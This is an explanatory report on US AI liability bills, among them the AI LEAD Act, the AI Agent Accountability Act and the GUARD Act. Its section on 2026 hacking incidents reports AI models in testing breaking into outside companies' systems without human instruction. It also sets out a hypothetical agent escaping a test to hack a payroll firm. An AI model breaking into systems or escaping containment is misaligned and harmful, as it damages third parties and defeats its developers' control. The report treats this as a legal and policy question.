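Several complaints about the bill concern its definition of AI, and these seem the most justified. The official title refers to "advanced" AI, but the definition does not. It covers methods "whether dynamic or static", which includes tax calculators, satnavs and probably spreadsheets. The coalition letter against S. 1993 also objected to a broad definition, but in this bill the definition creates liability. Because financial injury counts as harm, a bug in accounting software could lead to a federal claim without proof of carelessness. State tort law generally leaves purely financial losses from a faulty product to contract law. Congress could fix this by narrowing the definition.

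*Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, attacked both the bill and Hawley's proposal for federal testing of advanced models. It argued that companies would spend time and money "bubble-wrapping" their tools that could otherwise go to keeping the American lead in AI. The burden would probably be greatest for small developers. A National Law Review analysis of a later proposal with the same four kinds of claim warned that smaller firms may lack the resources to defend themselves against several enforcers at once.

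The sponsors reply that the bill does not dictate how to build AI. In *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, Durbin and Hawley write that it "simply incentivizes the development of safe AI systems". This is a fair answer to the charge of red tape, but not to the point about small firms, since the bill has no exemption or lower standard for them. One AI company, Bria AI, endorsed the bill. Its chief AI strategy officer, Vered Horesh, praised the bill in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* for "creating clear, transparent standards for responsible development". But the bill contains no such standards, and developers would learn what counts as reasonable care from verdicts in individual cases.

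JURIST quotes John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, who makes a more general case against strict liability for AI. He argues that courts see the people an AI system hurt but not the people it helped, so liability without fault could discourage systems that do more good than harm. The usual reply is that the maker of such a beneficial product can pay for the injuries out of its earnings, but this works less well for AI when much of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing. McGinnis's argument has less force against the two grounds for liability that require carelessness, because there a court can weigh what a safer design would have cost.

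The *Garcia* ruling alone worried some observers. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman wrote that plaintiffs' lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", but that early wins like Garcia's might also come to nothing.

Critics who object on free speech grounds have considerable precedent behind them. The American Enterprise Institute's commentary *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* points out that courts have often thrown out negligence and products claims that blamed films, games or other media for a suicide or a killing. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, called Conway's treatment of the question "cursory" in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The sponsors respond with a finding in the bill that it sets rules "without implicating expressive speech", but Congress cannot settle the constitutional question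 with such a finding.

The objection is much stronger against a suit over what a chatbot said than against one over a missing age check, which has little to do with speech. Conway distinguished between these two kinds of claim, but the bill does not. The problem is clearest for reputational injury. The fourth ground would seem to let someone like Mark Walters sue over a false statement without proving fault, which the Supreme Court has not allowed in defamation cases on matters of public concern since 1974.

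Barnes & Thornburg's lawyers were most troubled by the bill's retroactivity. It would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm and the conduct came earlier, and they saw possible problems of due process and fairness. The constitutional problem is probably the smaller one, because the Supreme Court generally lets Congress apply civil laws to past conduct if the text is clear and the reason is rational. But a company can't redesign a model it released in 2023, so liability for that model would compensate victims without deterring anyone, which is hard to reconcile with Durbin's argument about putting a price on conduct.

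The last objection is that the states already handle these claims. Lanphear notes that products liability has traditionally been state law and that a uniform federal version appears to be unprecedented. A filibuster blocked an attempt to pass one in the 1980s. Garcia survived a motion to dismiss and then settled, without a new statute. Courts are beginning to treat AI systems as products, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

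Supporters want the same rule for AI everywhere. Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said in the Judiciary Committee's release that the bill would extend to AI the standards that already apply to "cars, toys, or pharmaceuticals". The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers who would gain work from the bill, also endorsed it. Supporters have a point about uniformity, because *Garcia* was one trial judge's reading of Florida law, and a judge in another state might decide that a chatbot is a service. A much shorter bill could have addressed this by declaring AI systems to be products under existing state law.

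The bill also would not remove every existing defence. Barnes & Thornburg's lawyers wrote that calling AI a product rules out arguments for immunity under Section 230. That seems too confident, because S. 2937 does not mention Section 230, and a company could still argue that the words at issue came from someone else. Hawley's two approaches would have worked better together.

### Progress in Congress

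The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and the June 2026 record from BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, shows no later action. Peter Welch of Vermont and Angus King, an independent from Maine, signed on as cosponsors on 18 March 2026, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, followed a day later, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*. Blackburn put a similar federal products liability claim into her own much larger draft AI bill, according to Fox Rothschild's *Trump America AI Act Bill Sets Direction for Future US AI Regulation* (2026).

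The White House's position is less clear. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI, and lawyers at Leake & Andersson could not tell whether that policy would allow a bill like the AI LEAD Act.

No House version seems to exist. The closest proposal is the CLAIM Act, a draft that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 7 October 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from AI agents, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

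S. 2937 will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44 in the next Congress and have a large House majority. Durbin did not run for re-election, so Hawley will need another partner if he wants to reintroduce the bill.

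## Hacking by AI agents and the 2026 bills

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, without direct instructions from a person. Anthropic then reported that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). Meta also disclosed break-ins, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

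The parents who testified in 2025 had children who used a chatbot, whereas Hugging Face was what lawyers call a third party, because it was not using the agents that broke into it. Third parties avoid several obstacles the parents faced. They have not accepted any terms of service, so an AI company can't send them to arbitration or hold them to a $100 liability cap. A break-in is also hard to defend as speech or as content that someone else provided. But a hacked company mostly loses money, and courts are reluctant to make a careless defendant pay for a stranger's purely financial losses. The AI LEAD Act might not let such a company sue.

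One lawsuit over the breach came from a group even less directly affected by it. On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a public interest law group, sued OpenAI in a California state court (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group argues that it had to divert work and resources to respond to the incident. It wants an injunction against further unauthorised access, mainly under a state law on unfair business practices. A California law signed in 2025 stops defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted on its own. But the group also relies on the state's computer-crime law, so it alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access "with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Proving what the staff knew may be the hardest part of the case.

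### The hearing of 30 September

The next day Hawley chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents in a subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He had invited Altman, who declined; OpenAI said the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday. Hawley described an agent crashing a hospital's emergency room or shutting down a bank. According to Roll Call, he argued that if a company had made its product recklessly, "then it's the people who made it who should be responsible". Recklessness means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so a victim would find it harder to prove than negligence.

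Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, gave the most detailed advice on liability. He thought state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair practices could already be used to hold AI companies to account in civil cases, because judges can adapt old principles to new situations. He was less confident about criminal law, because hacking statutes often require proof of intent and Congress wrote them with human hackers in mind.

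LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm also suggested amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the 1986 federal law against hacking, so that consumers could sue developers and deployers when an AI agent carries out a cyberattack. He recommended strict liability for serious physical injury or death, which would mean that victims did not have to prove carelessness. The standard in Hawley's remarks would have required them to prove something worse than that.

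At the hearing, Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security firm, described an AI model that had guided an attacker into the control network of a water utility. This gap in the law arises when no human wanted the break-in, but in Gaudette's example a prosecutor can charge the human attacker under existing law.

Most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee talked about China. Rick Scott of Florida said the United States had to stay competitive in AI, and Joni Ernst of Iowa did not want it to "fall behind China". Ashley Moody of Florida was more interested in fraud, harm to children and incident reporting. The argument about China has some force against licensing or compulsory testing, which can delay every model, but less against a rule that makes a company pay after its agent breaks into someone else's computers, although fear of lawsuits can also slow a company down. Daniel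 Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, argued that American limits on the race to improve AI could slow Chinese progress as well.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Hawley's own answer was the AI Agent Accountability Act, which he and Murphy made public on 1 October. The fullest public summary seems to be a Chinese-language news report from Taiwan by 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. In that account, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in three ways:

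- An operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, would face criminal and civil liability for knowingly running one that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer would face both kinds of liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.
- The US Attorney General and the state attorneys general could bring cases against operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire in hacking offences.

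The first rule could refer to recklessness by the agent or by its operator. The operator is more likely, because software has no state of mind for a court to judge and Hawley had spoken of making users liable for reckless deployment.

The rule for developers is stricter than his remarks suggested. He had promised liability for reckless design, but "should have known" is a negligence standard. Most advanced models can hack to some degree, and a developer could hardly deny knowing this, so nearly every case would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Civil courts often decide such disputes. But Murphy has said that executives could go to jail, and applying this standard in criminal cases would be more troubling because American law rarely imprisons people for carelessness.

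The rule for developers would be hardest to apply to open-weight models, which users download and run on their own hardware. A user can remove the safeguards, and a court would then have to decide whether releasing the model at all was reasonable. If the developer was in China, an American victim might win the case but collect no damages.

Reports differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. Graham reported that they had, but Hawley and Murphy only "announced" it in their press releases of 1 October, which Targeted News Service carried, and LaCasse wrote of plans to introduce it. A bill gets a number after a senator introduces it by filing its text. Neither a text nor a number seems to be public, so the senators had probably not introduced the bill on 1 October, and its exact wording is therefore unsettled.

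### Could the victim sue?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already contains a private right of action. Under section 1030(g), any person or company that suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue the violator (govinfo, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*). The victim must usually show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, or a more serious effect such as physical injury or disrupted medical care. If the new bill adds offences to the same section, victims could sue over those too, unless the bill provides otherwise.

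But section 1030(g) bars suits "for the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". A developer that carelessly left out safeguards would argue that this exception covers it. Unless Hawley and Murphy change the exception, their bill could make careless developers liable to attorneys general but not to most of the people their agents harm.

Suppose a developer tests an agent's hacking ability with its safeguards switched off. The agent escapes from the test and enters a payroll company's servers, forcing the company to shut down for two days. Investigators, repairs and lost business cost the company $600,000.

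Under current law, the payroll company easily meets the $5,000 threshold, because the statute counts the cost of responding to an attack and the revenue lost while a service is down. It must also prove a violation. The offences that might apply all require that someone intended either the access or the damage, and the developer's staff wanted the agent to stay inside the test.

Cohen and colleagues, who are lawyers at Ballard Spahr, think a victim could still have a plausible claim under a provision about recklessly causing damage. They argue that switching off safeguards while leaving a route to outside networks could be reckless. They cite the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers, and a suit against Porsche over a remote software update that caused unintended damage to a car. These precedents help less than they seem to,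 because the provision requires intentional access even when the damage is reckless. Morris had written his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche had meant to reach the car. Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, also considers the question more complex when the actor is an autonomous agent. No court had decided the question when Cohen and colleagues wrote in August 2026.

The bill would remove this problem. The payroll company would not have to show that anyone intended the break-in, and a developer testing an agent's hacking ability would have known that the agent might hack, so the trial would be about the safeguards. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their risk assessments and the names of those who approved each decision to reduce safeguards. Such records could help a careful developer, but records showing that a manager overruled a warning would be the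 payroll company's best evidence.

The exception for negligent design might not stop this suit. The payroll company could argue that its complaint was about how the developer ran a test, not how it designed a product. It could also sue the developer as the agent's operator. The payroll company would be in a worse position if another business had bought the agent from the developer. The missing safeguards would then look much more like a design fault, and the buyer might be too small to pay damages.

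Even if the payroll company won, it could recover only its economic losses. That limit would not apply if the agent had disrupted a hospital's treatment of patients, so the emergency room Hawley mentioned could recover more kinds of damages than the bank. The workers whose records the agent copied would have a weak claim unless the breach had cost them money.

Victims also have to find out whom to sue within two years of the break-in or of discovering the damage. Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not identify its own models as the cause until days later. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the intrusion. A duty to report such incidents, which Moody asked the witnesses about, might therefore help victims as much as a new right to sue.

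### Harms too large to pay for

OpenAI could presumably pay for the harm to Hugging Face. A much larger attack might cost more than any developer owns, and the threat of damages would then be a less effective deterrent. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof". The blogger cyb3rcrim3 (2006) applied the term to ordinary hackers, most of whom have no assets worth suing for, but it can also apply to a large AI company if the disaster is big enough.

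Suppose a company can pay at most $50 billion, and its agent has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company's expected liability is only $50 million. If a $100 million precaution would remove the risk, the public would want the company to take it, but the company would save money by skipping it.

Ohm's strict liability would make a company pay more often, but it would not raise the maximum the company can pay. It could also weaken the incentive in the example. A company that takes reasonable care owes nothing under negligence, but under strict liability it would still lose everything in an accident that its care failed to prevent, so it gains less by being careful. The case for strict liability is stronger when a company can afford to pay for the harm it causes, especially if outsiders can't tell how carefully it behaved.

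Compulsory insurance would make more money available to pay claims against each company. An insurer would also charge a careless company more, or refuse to cover it. But insurers cap what they will pay, and they have no long record of AI disasters to base prices on. Nuclear power has a system of this kind. Federal law requires operators to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared fund after an accident, then limits their liability beyond that. The public or the victims bear any costs above the limit.

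The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a modest harm could easily have been a catastrophe, so that a company pays for the risk it took while it is still solvent. The payroll case would be a good candidate. However, section 1030(g) provides only compensatory damages, and the Supreme Court has said that punitive awards should rarely reach ten times the actual loss. Nine times $600,000 is $5.4 million, far too little to change the decision in the example above. Congress would have to write a new rule, which the Court might not accept.

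Prison is the one penalty that does not depend on a defendant's wealth, and Murphy's press release presented it as the bill's main selling point. The threat of prison would make executives more careful. But prosecutors would have to show what particular people did and knew, which is difficult in a large company, and a conviction after a disaster would not help the victims.

### Federal testing and the GUARD Act

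The remaining option is to test AI systems before they cause harm, which Hawley has supported since 2025. On 29 September of that year, the day he introduced the AI LEAD Act with Durbin, he and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy, and developers that use more than a set amount of computing power would have to take part, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. They would have to hand over code, training data and the model itself on request. Reason (2025) reported that a company that deployed a system without complying would face a fine of $1 million a day. The programme would look for risks such as losing control of a system or a foreign adversary using it as a weapon, and would recommend responses that might include nationalisation.

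Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". That describes its purpose reasonably well, and a future administration could misuse the power. Hawley's own warning about captured agencies also applies, because the department would depend on the companies for much of its information. But a check beforehand is still better than relying on lawsuits when a disaster could cause more damage than any company could pay for.

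The bill's timing is a more practical weakness. It requires developers to submit information before they deploy a system, but the 2026 break-ins happened while companies were still testing their models, so a check before deployment could have come too late. At the September hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing group Apollo Research, made a proposal that fits those incidents better. He wanted independent researchers to test models throughout development, with the same access as employees.

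A third approach, Hawley's GUARD Act (S. 3062), introduced on 28 October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. It would also create crimes for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), published by his office. In the earlier example of a 13-year-old with an eating disorder, the Act would ban companion chatbots for the girl, but her mother could not use it to seek compensation.

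The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously passed the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026, and none of Hawley's liability bills has gone that far. The act's narrow scope probably helped. Even Cruz had accepted liability for particular conduct in 2023, and a ban on sexual chatbots for children targets very specific conduct.

### The position in December 2026

The White House has treated hacking with AI mainly as a crime by the people who use the AI. On 2 June 2026 Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. He has preferred to rely on promises from developers, and on 29 September AI executives met at the White House to sign safety commitments that he called "morally binding". A victim cannot sue over a moral obligation, but a company that publicly promised certain safeguards might find it harder to argue later that they were unreasonable.

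Trump has also tried to discourage states from regulating AI. An executive order cannot by itself abolish a state's tort law, so suits like the one in California can continue. Congress could block such suits by preempting state law, and Blackburn's draft AI bill has a section on preemption. Murphy and Brian Schatz of Hawaii have introduced a bill to reverse Trump's order, according to *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, from Murphy's office.

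Democrats have written their own liability proposals. Trahan's CLAIM Act, the House draft of 7 October, is closer to what Hawley asked for in 2023 than his own latest bill is, because it focuses on helping injured people sue for damages. Another discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, had one Republican backer. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). This combination of liability and inspection during development would address both the break-ins and the harms too large to pay for, although most of the measures would not start for 18 months.

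The AI LEAD Act, the GUARD Act and the Risk Evaluation Act will all lapse in January unless they become law first. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders in September for a vote on their AI bill.

Hawley, Blumenthal and Murphy keep their seats, so they can try again. When the Democrats take over, Hawley will lose his subcommittee chairs and the power to call hearings like those of September 2025 and September 2026. But his vote may matter more. With 56 senators, the Democrats will need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, and few others in his party have shown much interest in letting people sue AI companies. The Democrats would need many more Republicans to override a veto by Trump.
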